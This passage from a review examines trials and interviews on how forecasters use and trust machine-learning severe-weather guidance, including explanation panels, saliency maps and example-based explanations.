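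For all three hazards, the non-experts' consensus forecasts with guidance had objective scores about as good as, or better than, those of individual experts without it. Flora and colleagues attribute this to the explicit probabilities in the guidance. Averaging several people's forecasts also often improves them, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts. The non-experts could also have reached these scores just by following good guidance closely.

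The experimental group scored better but was not significantly more confident than the control group, even though most of its members wrote that the guidance had made them more confident. The comparison between groups is better evidence than these self-reports because the control group shows how confident people would have felt anyway. The guidance may also have had opposing effects on confidence that cancelled out, since participants wrote that they felt able to issue higher probabilities when it matched their expectations and became less confident when it did not.

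Flora and colleagues had expected participants with the guidance and panel to need fewer other products, but these participants reported viewing more. Control participants most often reported viewing 6 to 10 Warn-on-Forecast products, while those with the guidance more often reported 11 to 15, or more than 15. Flora and colleagues suggest that participants looked for further evidence when the guidance highlighted an unexpected area. That would be a good sign, because people who simply accept guidance have no need to check it. A plainer explanation, given in NOAA's report, is that participants added the new products to the set they usually looked at. Nobody recorded which products participants opened, so we can't tell from the trial which explanation is right. The additional products may have improved the outlooks, although Flora and colleagues cite earlier research in which viewing more products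 did not reliably improve forecasts.

### Two days of wind forecasts

On 3 May 2022, the guidance highlighted the southern Ohio River valley and northwest Ohio, where the Warn-on-Forecast System itself predicted only weak winds. The experts with guidance included northwest Ohio in their outlooks for 4 to 5 pm, and observers reported damaging wind there. The experts without guidance badly underestimated the event. Over the afternoon, the experts with guidance gave more than a 5% chance of severe wind to an area nearly ten times as large as the one the other experts drew.

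A larger forecast area can be a better forecast. If a forecaster raises the probability from zero to 5% over additional territory, the Brier score improves as long as severe wind affects more than 2.5% of the points there.

On 26 May the difference was reversed, and the experts without guidance drew an area six times as large as those with it. Many participants outlined broad regions at 5%, but one of the two experts with guidance drew a small area that matched the wind reports well. This is only one forecaster's outlook, however, and another might have drawn something similar without machine-learning guidance.

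The 3 May case is the trial's clearest evidence that forecasters accepted correct guidance when other evidence pointed elsewhere. But a forecaster who blindly followed the guidance everywhere would also have included northwest Ohio. Testing whether forecasters can tell good guidance from bad requires days when the guidance was wrong and the experts without it were right. Flora and colleagues describe no such day, and they report that when the experts with guidance did poorly, those without it did too.

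The guidance apparently did little harm, which is reassuring, but the trial can therefore hardly be used to measure overreliance. One likely reason for the lack of harm is that both groups were using the Warn-on-Forecast System, which also supplies the machine-learning models' inputs. If that system puts a storm in the wrong place, it can mislead both groups. Forecasters could still have relied too much on the machine-learning guidance on a smaller scale, such as in one corner of an outlook that was good overall, but a comparison of whole days would miss this.

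### Mixed reactions to the panel

The panel's developers wanted it to make forecasters more confident in the guidance, as Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2023) state in *Evaluation of the Warn-on-Forecast Machine Learning System*, a conference abstract on the same trial. The surveys therefore covered whether the panel was useful and how it affected confidence, but not whether it had helped anyone notice a bad forecast.

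Most participants rated the panel at least somewhat useful for all three hazards, though they rated it slightly below the guidance itself. Their written comments were less favourable. Flora and colleagues count 104 of 122 respondents as having used the panel, yet lack of use was one of the main themes in the comments, and many people said they had barely looked at it or had not looked at all. Many felt neutral about its effect on their confidence. Those who said it helped usually said they understood the model's inputs better, while others complained of information overload.

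People who made little use of the panel said it was unfamiliar and they weren't sure how to use it to change their outlooks. Their uncertainty is understandable. Learning that a storm's wind shear is typical of past severe storms doesn't help a forecaster decide whether a 30% chance of hail should be 20% or 40%, particularly if the forecaster has already seen the shear on another map.

The next-day survey also showed participants a still image of two designs, one with the same variables for every storm and one with variables chosen for the particular storm. The storm-specific design was the most common choice, followed by no preference. One participant wanted the fixed list in regions where severe wind is common and the storm-specific list where it is rare. Another suggested showing two or three variables of each kind together. Others asked to see the designs in use before choosing, which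 seems wise because nobody had forecast with the storm-specific version. The preference for that version is a reason to test it, but not evidence that it would improve forecasts.

Developers can produce storm-specific explanations for a random forest. In *Making Sense of Random Forest-Based Severe Weather Forecasts Using Tree Interpreter*, Mazurek, Hill and Schumacher (2023) worked on one such method, Tree Interpreter, for another set of severe weather forecasts. It follows a case down each decision tree and credits each change in the probability to the variable at that branch. If the probability starts at 5%, rises to 12% at a branch on wind shear and then to 20% at a branch on instability, shear receives 7 percentage points and instability 8. Averaging over all the trees gives each variable's contribution to the forecast. This is a feature attribution, unlike the 2022 panel, and it would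 show when two random forests had reached different probabilities for different reasons. Mazurek and colleagues argue that forecasters need such methods partly because verification and testbed evaluations mostly judge a model after the event.

### Why the gain cannot be credited to the panel

The experimental group had both the machine-learning guidance and the panel, and the control group had neither. The difference in skill therefore combines the effects of the guidance, the panel, the additional products that participants viewed and perhaps the introductory overview. Nobody can separate these effects without a group that received only the guidance.

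Most of the gain probably came from the guidance. Many participants hardly used the panel, and few said it changed their forecasts. The experts' improvement was also most convincing for wind, where earlier studies of machine-learning guidance had typically found the largest gains. The panel may still have had a small effect in either direction, since it may have helped some people understand the guidance better and taken time from others.

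Comparing the participants who opened the panel with those who did not wouldn't show whether it helped, because people chose when to open it. If they opened it mainly when the guidance surprised them, it would be associated with difficult storms and poor scores even if it had helped. It would also be associated with good scores, without having had any effect, if the most careful forecasters used it most.

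Flora and colleagues suggest that participants with the guidance may have overtrusted it. People who apply to a testbed are often eager to try new tools, and the participants' forecasting experience varied widely. Flora and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices were more likely to adopt new guidance, especially when unaware of its errors and biases. Overtrust would not have shown up in the trial's scores, because the guidance was good on average.

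Some evidence counts against general overtrust. Flora and colleagues also describe participants as reluctant to trust the guidance fully after so little practice, which fits with forecasters saying in interviews that their trust grows with repeated use. Many participants reported using the guidance as a "ruler" to adjust the position and size of probabilities they had already drawn. But most of the 82 who explained where it fitted into their work mentioned using it at both the start and the end. Someone who looks at the guidance first may anchor on it, which would make a later comparison a weak independent check.

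The organizers put all the 2022 outlooks online. If the guidance for those afternoons still exists too, researchers could compare how closely the experimental group followed it where it was right and where it was wrong, using the control group's outlooks to estimate what the forecasters would have drawn unaided. That could show whether participants overtrusted the guidance, but not whether the panel made them more or less discerning, because everyone who had the guidance also had the panel.

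### Later trials at the testbed

After 2022, the testbed turned to a newer product, WoFS-PHI, which combines the Warn-on-Forecast System with ProbSevere. *Feedback on Machine-Learning-Based Spatial Severe Weather Probabilities* (Loken, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation in the 2023 spring experiment. Participants reviewed the product's forecasts the day after and said how useful they were and what area each probability should cover. They generally preferred radii of 15 and 30 kilometres and found the product most useful when storms were beginning to form. Many wanted higher probabilities, which would make the guidance more decisive but not necessarily more accurate.

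A separate three-week experiment in 2023 came closer to everyday forecasting. Each week, one or two Storm Prediction Center forecasters and three from local offices worked through four past events as if they were happening live, according to Heinselman, Loken and colleagues (2024) in *Forecasters' Use of Warn-on-Forecast System Probabilistic Hazard Information (WoFS-PHI)*. The local forecasters divided the work as they might on a shift, with one analysing the weather, one issuing warnings and one handling communications. In surveys and interviews, forecasters then described how they had used the guidance and what had been difficult. Neither abstract mentions an explanation graphic.

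The 2024 spring experiment again compared groups with and without machine-learning guidance (WoFS-PHI), this time for outlooks up to two hours ahead. Clark, Jirak and colleagues (2024) report in *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2024* that participants rated the outlooks from the group with the guidance 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was 0.30 for hail, 0.41 for wind and 0.74 for tornadoes. Second-hour outlooks made with the guidance were rated about the same as first-hour outlooks made without it. Most participants said the guidance had at least a moderate influence on where they drew their probabilities and how high they set them. They reported trusting it almost as much as they trusted the established Warn-on-Forecast products.

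Clark and colleagues describe no explanation graphic in their account of this comparison. If participants had none, their higher ratings suggest that forecasters can benefit from this kind of guidance without an explanation, which would fit the reading that the guidance produced most of the 2022 gain. But the two trials used different guidance, time periods and rating scales, so the difference between their results would not isolate the effect of the panel. The 2024 results are also preliminary and consist of people's ratings rather than scores against storm reports. Neither trial compared guidance with an explanation to the same guidance without one.

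The 2022 panel would need to be redesigned before anyone could test it with the newer products, because users had to click a storm track, whereas WoFS-PHI gives probabilities for places. NOAA's *Improving the watch to warning space with PHI and WoFS* uses examples from March 2025 to show how these probabilities appear as contours in the agency's forecast viewer. In the version meant for warnings, the contours update every five minutes. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance* (2026) also uses a grid, for guidance two to six hours ahead, with models trained and tested on 108 days from 2019 to 2023. To adapt the panel, a developer would have to choose which area to explain, as for a saliency map, and then which past cases to compare it with.

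## The Korean prototypes with and without explanations

In Korea, Kim and colleagues compared the same guidance with and without explanations, which the American trials had not done, but they did so only by asking four forecasters for ratings. They were building explanations for a rain model from the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences, the research arm of Korea's weather agency. The work ran from April 2022 to April 2023 and first appeared at a conference in 2023, before the large forecasting centres began using AI models in daily operations.

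### Three needs and three modules

The team held sixteen online meetings with the institute and three in-person consultations with outside experts to work out what forecasters wanted explained. Starting from a bank of standard questions that people ask about AI systems, they identified three needs: how well the model performs in different kinds of rain, the reasoning behind its output, and how confident it is at each location. They built a module for each need.

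To show performance by rainfall type, a classifier first sorts the current radar images into no rain or one of five types that Korean forecasters often use, such as an isolated thunderstorm or a monsoon front over the south. The display then shows how the rain model scored on cases of that type. The classifier was right 93% of the time, but the team had only 24 labelled cases of inland cyclones, so its test set held about five. The rain model scored best on inland cyclones at one hour, but that ranking may rest on very few cases.

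The reasoning module uses feature attribution. Forecasters predicting weather a few hours ahead watch how storm cells move, grow and die. They wanted to know which early signs had driven the prediction so they could monitor those places more closely, which is a different use from catching the model's mistakes.

The confidence module corrects the model's overconfidence before displaying a percentage for each pixel. Before correction, the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of predictions that were right was 32 percentage points at a lead time of six hours. The correction divides the raw scores for each class of rain by a number that a second network sets for each pixel. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for heavy, light and no rain convert to an 87% confidence in heavy rain. Dividing them by 2 lowers that to 67%, but heavy rain still has the highest score, so the forecast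 doesn't change. The correction reduced the gap at six hours to less than one point, but at four hours it was still 17 points.

### Choosing an attribution method and reading its maps

Kim and colleagues chose an attribution method using an incremental deletion test. Each method ranks the parts of the radar input by their influence on the prediction. The tester removes the top few per cent, runs the model again, scores the new forecast, and repeats this with a larger share removed. If the ranking reflects what the model used, the score should fall steeply at first. For example, if removing the top tenth cuts a score from 0.60 to 0.30 under one ranking and to 0.45 under another, the first ranking is better at identifying the influential inputs. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, did best. The test measures only fidelity, not whether a forecaster would understand the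 resulting maps.

The team also showed outside experts maps from extreme rainfall cases in which the physical processes should have been easy to recognize. Two of the maps seemed to match those processes. One, from a cyclone, appeared to mark scattered storm cells that were dying out as they moved against an advancing cold front. The other highlighted an area along the Taebaek Mountains where moist air from the seas on both sides of Korea was converging and rising.

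These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the model's inputs were radar images, coordinates and dates, with no wind, humidity or terrain height. The map could show that rain echoes near the mountains mattered, but the experts had to add the explanation about converging air themselves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that with radar alone, the maps can show only the horizontal movement of storm cells.

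The remaining map, from a monsoon front moving east, was brightest along the edge of the radar's coverage. The team considered this an artefact, probably caused by rain arriving from beyond the radar's range. But the first sign of such rain appears at the edge, so the model may have relied on those pixels. If it did, the odd-looking map was faithful, and a forecaster could have used it to see that much of the approaching system was missing from the input. The team do not say whether any of the three forecasts turned out well, so we can't tell from the maps whether an expert's verdict on an explanation is related to the quality of the forecast.

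### The limited reach of the rain model

Attribution was more informative when the team used it to study the model as a whole. A network's receptive field is the area of the input that can influence the prediction at a single point. The Korean model's design limits this area to a square 398 km on a side. Kim and colleagues averaged the attribution maps of 75 samples to find out how much of it the trained model uses, and found that the influential area was only about 300 km across.

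Rain moving at 60 km/h covers 150 km in two and a half hours. At longer lead times, the rain that will arrive overhead starts outside the area the model uses, and the team conclude that its forecasts may be guesses from about three hours onwards. The limit is longer for slower rain, at five hours for rain moving at 30 km/h and six hours for rain moving at 25 km/h.

The model's scores fit this account, though all such forecasts get worse further ahead. For heavy rain one hour ahead, its F1 score (which combines hits, misses and false alarms) was 0.60, against 0.48 for Google's MetNet. The two were level at two and three hours, and the Korean model scored lower from four hours on.

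Thunderstorm forecasts around the Alps provide better evidence for the mechanism. In *Physical Scales Matter*, Metzl, Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a network, one of which also received a projection of where the wind would have carried the clouds and lightning by the forecast time. The projection lets the network use information about storms that would otherwise be too far away, so it should help mainly at long lead times and in strong winds, and it did. With the projection, the Brier skill score was 10.8% higher at three hours and 2.2% higher at two and a half, with no gain on average at shorter lead times.

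In one of their cases, on 2 August 2019, winds of about 80 km/h were steering a storm from the Adriatic towards inland Croatia. Air moving at that speed travels 160 km in two hours, but the network's prediction at any point depends only on inputs within about 110 km in each direction. The ordinary network missed the eastern part of the storm, but the network with the projection predicted it.

Metzl and colleagues calculated their network's reach from its design, without saliency maps, and a developer could have found most of the Korean model's problem the same way. Attribution added the finding that the trained model uses less of the input than its design allows. For rain moving at 60 km/h, this lowers the limit from about three hours and twenty minutes to two and a half hours.

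The averaged Korean map also showed higher saliency to the west, where most of the country's weather comes from. Vahid Yousefnia found something similar in a Munich thesis, where a saliency map suggested that a thunderstorm model had learned the direction storms usually travel. Relying on the usual direction is sensible on most days but could be a weakness when easterly winds bring rain to Korea's east coast. An average over 75 samples can't show what the model does on those days.

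Developers learned from all this before any forecaster had to make a decision. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly distinguishes developers, who may want diagnostics that expose a model's weaknesses, from forecasters, who may want to test whether what the model has learned is physically plausible. A forecaster on shift would probably get more from a plain warning about fast-moving rain beyond two and a half hours than from the map that led to it.

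### Four forecasters rate the prototypes

Four forecasters from Korea's weather agency then tried three versions of the interface. Prototype A showed only the model's predictions. Prototype B added the three modules. Prototype C simplified the reasoning module and added weather maps that the model had not used, so that forecasters could check its predictions against other data. The forecasters used five-point scales to rate whether they could trust the prediction and whether each module was easy to understand and likely to be useful in practice.

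The forecasters trusted the predictions more in prototypes B and C than in A. Kim and colleagues report that the performance and confidence modules increased trust to some extent. But the forecasters found the attribution module hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use it. They were equally doubtful about using the confidence module, because they often have to decide quickly and both modules took effort to read. They also wanted any such display linked to the systems they already use.

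With only four forecasters, even a unanimous rise in trust would be weak evidence. If the explanations made no difference and each person's rating was as likely to go up as down, all four would go up one time in sixteen. The forecasters were also rating a project that its developers had brought to them, and they may have guessed which versions were meant to be better. In Prototype C, the added weather maps alone could have raised trust, and forecasters would have such maps anyway on a normal shift.

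According to the abstract, the explanations "increase decision utility and user trust". The ratings support the claim about trust, at least for these four people. But nobody issued a forecast, so there was no decision to improve and nothing to verify. "Decision utility" can only refer to how useful the forecasters expected the modules to be, and they expected to make little use of two of the three. The test also doesn't show that saliency maps in particular make forecasters more willing to accept guidance, because the trust ratings compared whole prototypes and the saliency map was the part that forecasters understood least.

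### Similar past cases instead of heat maps

The group's next project moved away from heat maps, partly because people had found them hard to understand. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explains a prediction by showing three past cases that the rain model processed similarly. It also names the weather mechanisms that seem to be involved, such as a stationary front or a typhoon.

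The system takes the numbers from the network's narrowest layer, where the radar images are most compressed, and separates them by rain system. For each of 63 mechanisms, or "concepts", the team trained a simple classifier to estimate from these numbers the probability that the mechanism is present. The labels came mostly from forecasters' reports on past events and from institute studies of heavy rain. A search engine then looks for past cases with similar numbers, using only the 300 units that best distinguish the most likely concepts. The forecaster sees the radar images of the three closest cases, with the five most probable concepts for each.

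The classifiers labeled about 77% of held-out cases correctly. Of the three cases retrieved for each query, just under half on average shared its label. That is respectable with dozens of possible labels, but a forecaster would often see a case with a different label.

The case studies tested whether the results agreed with meteorological knowledge. For a long east-west band of heavy summer rain, the system identified a stationary front and the edge of the North Pacific High, a pairing that brings much of Korea's summer rain, and it retrieved similar bands. Kim and colleagues also checked whether the concepts influenced the forecast. When they shifted the network's internal numbers towards "easterlies rainfall" in a case from November 2020, the predicted area of heavier rain grew, and it shrank when they shifted them the other way. This check is useful because a classifier can detect a pattern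 inside a network even if that pattern plays no part in the prediction.

Two further cases involved errors. Melting snow reflects radar strongly and can look like heavy rain, an effect called the bright band. The classifiers labelled bright-band cases as convection, the rising air that produces storms, with nearly 100% probability and almost no variation among five versions trained on different parts of the data. Their predictions for drizzle were uncertain. The team suggest that engineers could use both patterns to debug the model, and the uncertainty over drizzle points to something the model represents poorly.

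The bright-band result is more worrying for forecasters. The team knew from written reports that the radar had been misleading. A forecaster who didn't know this would see a false prediction of heavy rain supported by a familiar mechanism, named with near certainty. Real storms can presumably receive the same confident label, so the forecaster couldn't detect the mistake from the label alone. Kim and colleagues describe the interface as ready to deploy on the agency's internal network, but they report no test of whether forecasters make better decisions with it.

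### Evaluations elsewhere

A more recent evaluation of attribution displays, in Germany, also relied on ratings. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) displayed the results of three attribution methods for a random forest side by side, along with decision rules extracted from its trees. The forest classified 2,148 events by whether a physics-based weather model, observations or both had shown ice in the clouds. Two visualization experts and one expert in meteorological data tried the display. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction". The expert in meteorological data had more trouble than the others connecting the rules to the attributions. None of them had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so their answers about overtrust only describe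 how they expected to behave.

Switzerland's weather service tested a deep-learning system, COALITION-4, with its forecasters, apparently without explanations. According to MeteoSwiss' *Nowcasting of Thunderstorm Hazards with Deep Learning* (2025), forecasters compared it with the existing system during the 2025 storm season and concluded that it was more accurate. In verification over 2020 to 2024, COALITION-4 detected 65% of thunderstorm events, compared with 54% for the existing system. Its false alarm ratio was 38% instead of 56%, and its critical success index was 46% instead of 32%. It went into operation in summer 2026 and now alerts the public to hail, heavy rain and lightning, as Swissinfo's *MétéoSwiss adopts AI for thunderstorm warnings* reports.

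The Korean group had argued that lack of interpretability was a key obstacle to using deep learning in operations. In Switzerland, better scores and a season of side-by-side use seem to have been enough for adoption. But the Swiss system generates its warnings automatically, and a service can reasonably adopt such a system for its average accuracy even if its forecasters cannot reliably tell which individual warnings are wrong.

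## What forecasters say they need to know about AI guidance

The most detailed evidence on how much forecasters themselves care about explanations comes from *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 16 US National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022. Global AI models had not yet entered operational forecasting, so the interviews dealt with guidance for particular storm hazards.

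### Twenty attributes, rated twice

Each forecaster came from a different local office. Their experience ranged from 1 to 29 years, with a median of 16. Before the interview, they recalled a recent severe-weather event that had been hard to forecast. With that event in mind, they rated 20 attributes of guidance as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They rated every attribute twice, once for getting to know a new product and once for using it on shift.

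At least half of the forecasters called these seven attributes essential in both settings:

- being able to compare the guidance with observations
- knowing its failure modes
- knowing how it verifies
- knowing how it verifies compared with other guidance
- being able to interact with it on screen
- being able to sample the output and see the inputs behind it
- knowing what the input variables are

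Most items on the list are about performance. Two concern inputs, but naming the input variables and showing their values would satisfy both, and ProbSevere's display already provides something similar.

Other attributes mattered mainly in training or mainly on shift. For training, most forecasters thought it essential to examine the guidance's predictions for past cases. All thought it at least useful to know why the guidance works or fails, how it arrives at its output, and what data its developers trained it on. On shift, most wanted to compare the guidance with similar products valid at the same time and to see how it had changed from one run to the next.

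Two of the 20 items resemble feature attribution. One, which comes close to describing saliency maps, is knowing what the guidance "deemed as the most important information", with variable rankings and "attribution heatmaps" as examples. The other is knowing how the model weights each input. Neither is among the 13 attributes that Cains and colleagues name when they report what forecasters valued most. Apparently, fewer than half of the forecasters called either one essential, even for training.

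Many forecasters may still have thought them useful. The heat-map item also combined a global ranking of variables with a local map for one prediction, and forecasters rated it from a one-line description. Someone who had never used a saliency map would have had trouble judging whether they needed one.

### What raised their trust

In the interviews, nine forecasters looked at storm mode guidance from a neural network, which estimated how likely a storm was to be a supercell (a storm with a rotating updraft), part of a line of storms, or disorganized. The other seven looked at a random forest's probabilities of severe hail. Both products were new to the forecasters and predicted up to 36 hours ahead.

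After a one-slide introduction, the forecasters rated how trustworthy the guidance was from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). They then read six pieces of information about it, thinking aloud, and sorted each by whether it raised, lowered or didn't change their trust. At the end, they rated the guidance again.

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the seven forecasters who saw the hail guidance declined to give a first rating because they felt they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. The table shows how many forecasters reacted in each way to each piece of information.

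| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training of the model | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Verification | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm mode only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with the Storm Prediction Center's forecast (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm mode only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

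Of the 94 reactions in the table, 71 were increases in trust and only 3 were decreases. This is encouraging for a developer who wants forecasters to adopt a product, but it doesn't show that the information made forecasters better at judging the product. Cains and colleagues didn't show anyone a version with poor scores or unsuitable training data, so we can't tell whether trust would have fallen when it should have.

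Information about the developers raised trust for 11 of the 16 forecasters, partly because the team included people with forecasting experience. The team's experience is a sensible reason to take a product seriously, but knowing about it can't help a forecaster recognize a bad hail forecast. A saliency map could also raise trust for reasons that have little to do with the storm it explains.

Forecasters sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. The storm-mode network was trained on output from one physics-based model and then applied to another. Two forecasters trusted it less for this reason, while four trusted it more after seeing the comparison, in some cases because the storms were where their experience with the second model led them to expect. People had labelled the training images by hand, which reassured several forecasters but worried others, who knew that experts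 often disagree about storm mode.

Two forecasters said they had too little information to interpret the verification scores. Another read the hail scores correctly but doubted that reading because the model seemed to do well with low-probability events, which guidance usually handles badly.

The final ratings didn't mean that forecasters were ready to use the guidance. Nobody gave it a 10, and one forecaster who gave it an 8 said they still wouldn't trust it completely, because machine learning can produce spurious results and they had seen only about two cases.

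### Whether the guidance fits a forecaster's picture of the atmosphere

Forecasters first checked the guidance against their conceptual models, which are their mental pictures of how the atmosphere is structured and how different kinds of storm develop. One saw storms evolving as expected in the storm-mode guidance and rated it "a solid 8". Another read the probabilities together as a line of storms from Louisiana to Alabama, perhaps with an embedded supercell, a combination that does occur. A radar-style picture beneath the probabilities let forecasters compare each label with the storm's shape.

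Physical plausibility in this sense mostly describes the forecast rather than the reasons behind it. Forecasters wanted to know the reasons when the output surprised them. One noticed a supercell behind a leading line of storms, where they wouldn't generally expect one, and wanted to know the inputs so they could look them up. They mentioned updraft helicity, a measure of rotation in rising air, as a possible cause. Cains and colleagues see an opportunity for explanation methods here, and it is probably the strongest case for an attribution display in these interviews. If the map highlighted a track of strong rotation, the forecaster could check whether the track was believable and discount the supercell if it was not.

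Another forecaster wanted to know which factors the model considered because it would save time. If they knew that the product already took wind shear and instability into account, they wouldn't need to check all the other parameters. But those checks might also reveal that the guidance is wrong, so an explanation that replaces them could increase overreliance.

Plausibility is a weaker test when the forecaster and the guidance disagree, which is when discernment matters. Forecasters judge the guidance using the same conceptual model that produced their own forecast, so guidance that contradicts their forecast will often look implausible even if it is right. Suppose that the guidance is right in 60% of disagreements and the forecaster is right in the other 40%, and that the guidance looks plausible in 30% of the cases where it is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong. A forecaster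 who accepts only plausible-looking guidance will be right in 50% of disagreements, while one who always follows the guidance will be right in 60%. On 3 May 2022 in the Oklahoma trial, for example, the machine-learning guidance correctly highlighted areas of damaging wind where the underlying physics-based forecasts were weak.

An explanation could help in such cases if it pointed out something the forecaster had overlooked. But it could have no effect if the forecaster judged it by the same expectations and rejected it along with the guidance. The forecaster who gave the solid 8 seemed aware of the problem, adding that guidance would not necessarily be wrong if it didn't fit their conceptual model. Cains and colleagues did not cover how forecasters respond when an explanation contradicts their conceptual model in their interviews, but they propose studying it.

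### A mental library of successes and failures

Over time, forecasters learn which models do better in which situations. One described this knowledge as a "catalog or library in their mind". When experienced forecasters recognize a weather pattern, they recall how each model has performed in it before, then favour one or adjust its output. Another forecaster preferred one model because its errors were consistent. If a model regularly forecasts gusts 10 miles an hour too high ahead of a cold front, for instance, a forecaster can subtract 10. Erratic errors are harder to correct, even when they are smaller on average.

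Cains and colleagues describe three overlapping phases in which forecasters build this knowledge. Forecasters look at the new product and the information that comes with it, explore it further outside their forecasting duties, and then watch it in real weather, perhaps beginning to use it. One forecaster said other people's recommendations, or a good result elsewhere, would not persuade them until they had tried a product themselves. Another did small case studies of summer storms. A third described going back over an event afterwards to ask whether a new tool would have helped.

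It takes a long time to learn from personal experience where guidance fails. Suppose guidance fails on 10% of ordinary storms and 30% of some unusual type, and a forecaster becomes suspicious of a type after seeing guidance fail on at least three of ten cases. After ten unusual storms, the forecaster has only about a 62% chance of having noticed the problem. There is also a 7% chance of wrongly suspecting a type on which guidance fails only 10% of the time. If the office gets two of the unusual storms a year, collecting ten cases takes five years, and the model may be replaced before then. ECMWF introduced the second version of its AI model about 15 months after the first became operational, and a forecaster can't be sure that a retrained model will fail on the same storms.

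A developer can shorten the process by testing the model on many past storms and publishing its failure modes, which may be why forecasters valued that information so highly. The Korean forecasters who worked with Kim and colleagues also wanted to know how the model performed in different kinds of rain. Experiments in other fields have tested whether people make better decisions when they have this kind of information.

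Germany's weather service gave its forecasters time to build this experience with a global AI model before it went into operation. According to *AICON* (2026), they evaluated the model almost daily and compared it with others, mainly for forecasts of up to three days over Germany and central Europe. They considered its rain forecasts as good as those of ICON, the service's physics-based model. In a few extreme situations the AI model underestimated the heaviest rain, but so did the other models.

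The service wanted forecasters to learn the model's properties, come to trust it, and give feedback for further development. Forecasters who build trust this way could at least adjust that trust when the model makes mistakes. But the evaluation used no quantitative measures, so it can't show whether forecasters learned to recognize individual bad forecasts or simply became comfortable with a model that was usually good.

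### Inner workings or a good record

Forecasters disagree about how much they need to know about how a model works. One told Cains and colleagues that if a model performed well, they wouldn't need to know what was in it. Another thought knowing how a model is put together was essential to understanding its output. A third wanted to know what went into a model at first but cared less once they trusted it, except where the model was especially sensitive to something such as humidity.

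Part of the disagreement is about timing. The forecaster who most wanted to understand everything, "as a scientist", ruled out doing so while issuing warnings. Another wanted to use training before the season to learn how the storm-mode probabilities were produced, rather than learn this on the day of a severe event. A third sometimes wished they knew more about what went into a product but had no time to find out during major events. The attribute ratings fit these comments, since knowing why guidance works or fails ranked highly for training but not for work on shift.

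A saliency map explains one forecast, so the obvious time to use it is on shift, when forecasters have the least time to study a model's reasoning. Saliency maps might work better in training, with archived storms whose outcomes are known. Forecasters could look at the maps for a dozen failed hail predictions and perhaps find a common cause. That would give them a rule about when to distrust the model, which they could apply on shift without seeing another map.

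*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines these 16 interviews with 13 more about guidance for coastal fog, conducted between December 2022 and July 2023. More than half of the participants in the combined study were also in the earlier one, so its agreement with the earlier results is only partly independent confirmation.

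The larger group was also divided. Several forecasters cared mainly about how well a product verified and whether it helped with difficult forecasts. Another said that forecasters don't trust black boxes even when they have seen good verification, and need "a bit of a peek under the hood". They wanted to see the inputs and what the AI was picking up on, which is close to a request for feature attribution. As an example, they said people trusted the National Blend of Models more once they could see the forecasts that went into it, but they didn't say that people made fewer mistakes as a result.

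One of the fog forecasters, who had used machine learning in graduate research, was more worried about too much trust. They feared that forecasters would come to rely on a tool and then use it in conditions its training data did not cover, with no physical laws constraining its output. For extreme weather, they would choose a physics-based model over a machine-learning model trained on only one such case in the county. This forecaster would need to know whether today's weather resembles the training data. A saliency map doesn't show that, because it marks influential inputs the same way for unprecedented and familiar storms.

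Wirz and colleagues also randomly assigned forecasters to hear the products described as AI or as "new guidance". The interviewers told 12 forecasters only at the end that the product was AI, though several had already worked it out, mostly from the description of the technique. None of the 12 said it made them think less of the product, and some became more enthusiastic. One admitted that they would probably assume a product that used machine learning was better than one that didn't, but recognized that this wasn't the right way to think. Forecasters can apparently be ready to accept AI guidance before they see an explanation.

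Several forecasters believed that AI guidance would keep learning from its own mistakes, but developers generally train a model once and then use it unchanged, perhaps retraining it from time to time. A forecaster who believes that the model has already corrected a past failure may stop watching for that failure. A short statement of when the developers last trained the model would correct this misunderstanding, whereas a saliency map would not.

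No one in these interviews opposed using AI in forecasting. Wirz and colleagues caution that people may have been reluctant to object in front of the researchers, and that sceptics may have declined to take part. Later interviewees had more reservations about AI, though they still supported it, as AI products were becoming more familiar.

### Forecasters and researchers want different things

*An assessment of how domain experts evaluate Machine Learning in operational meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) tested the common claim that forecasters hesitate to use machine learning because it is opaque. It surveyed forecasters, researchers and academics at the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment, a year before the trial with the predictor panel. Participants evaluated machine-learning products much as they evaluated other guidance.

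The result makes sense because few forecasters can follow the inner workings of modern physics-based models either. They know these models mainly by their track records and tendencies. If they judge machine learning the same way, its opacity may be less of a barrier than developers of explanations assume. Even so, Harrison and colleagues conclude that products need to behave in ways people can explain, and that forecasters need thorough training.

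Forecasters, researchers and academics differed over what makes a new product succeed in operations, so developers can't safely rely on their own sense of what forecasters need. Harrison (2022), in *Machine Learning Co-Production in Operational Meteorology*, instead involved Storm Prediction Center forecasters in development and used their knowledge to create two products. One predicts lightning hazards, and the other imitates the center's severe-weather watches, updating them as the threat moves.

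The word "explainable" may cause some of the misunderstanding. In a 2024 conference abstract, *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues asked more than 25 forecasters what the word meant to them. In the preliminary results, forecasters talked about their own experience with a product, its interface, and how they would use it when communicating with colleagues, emergency managers and broadcasters. AI researchers usually mean technical properties of the model by it. A forecaster who asks for explainable guidance may want help telling a county official why hail is likely. For that purpose, a sentence about strong updrafts would probably be more useful than a coloured patch on a radar image.

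### Fine detail and physical consistency

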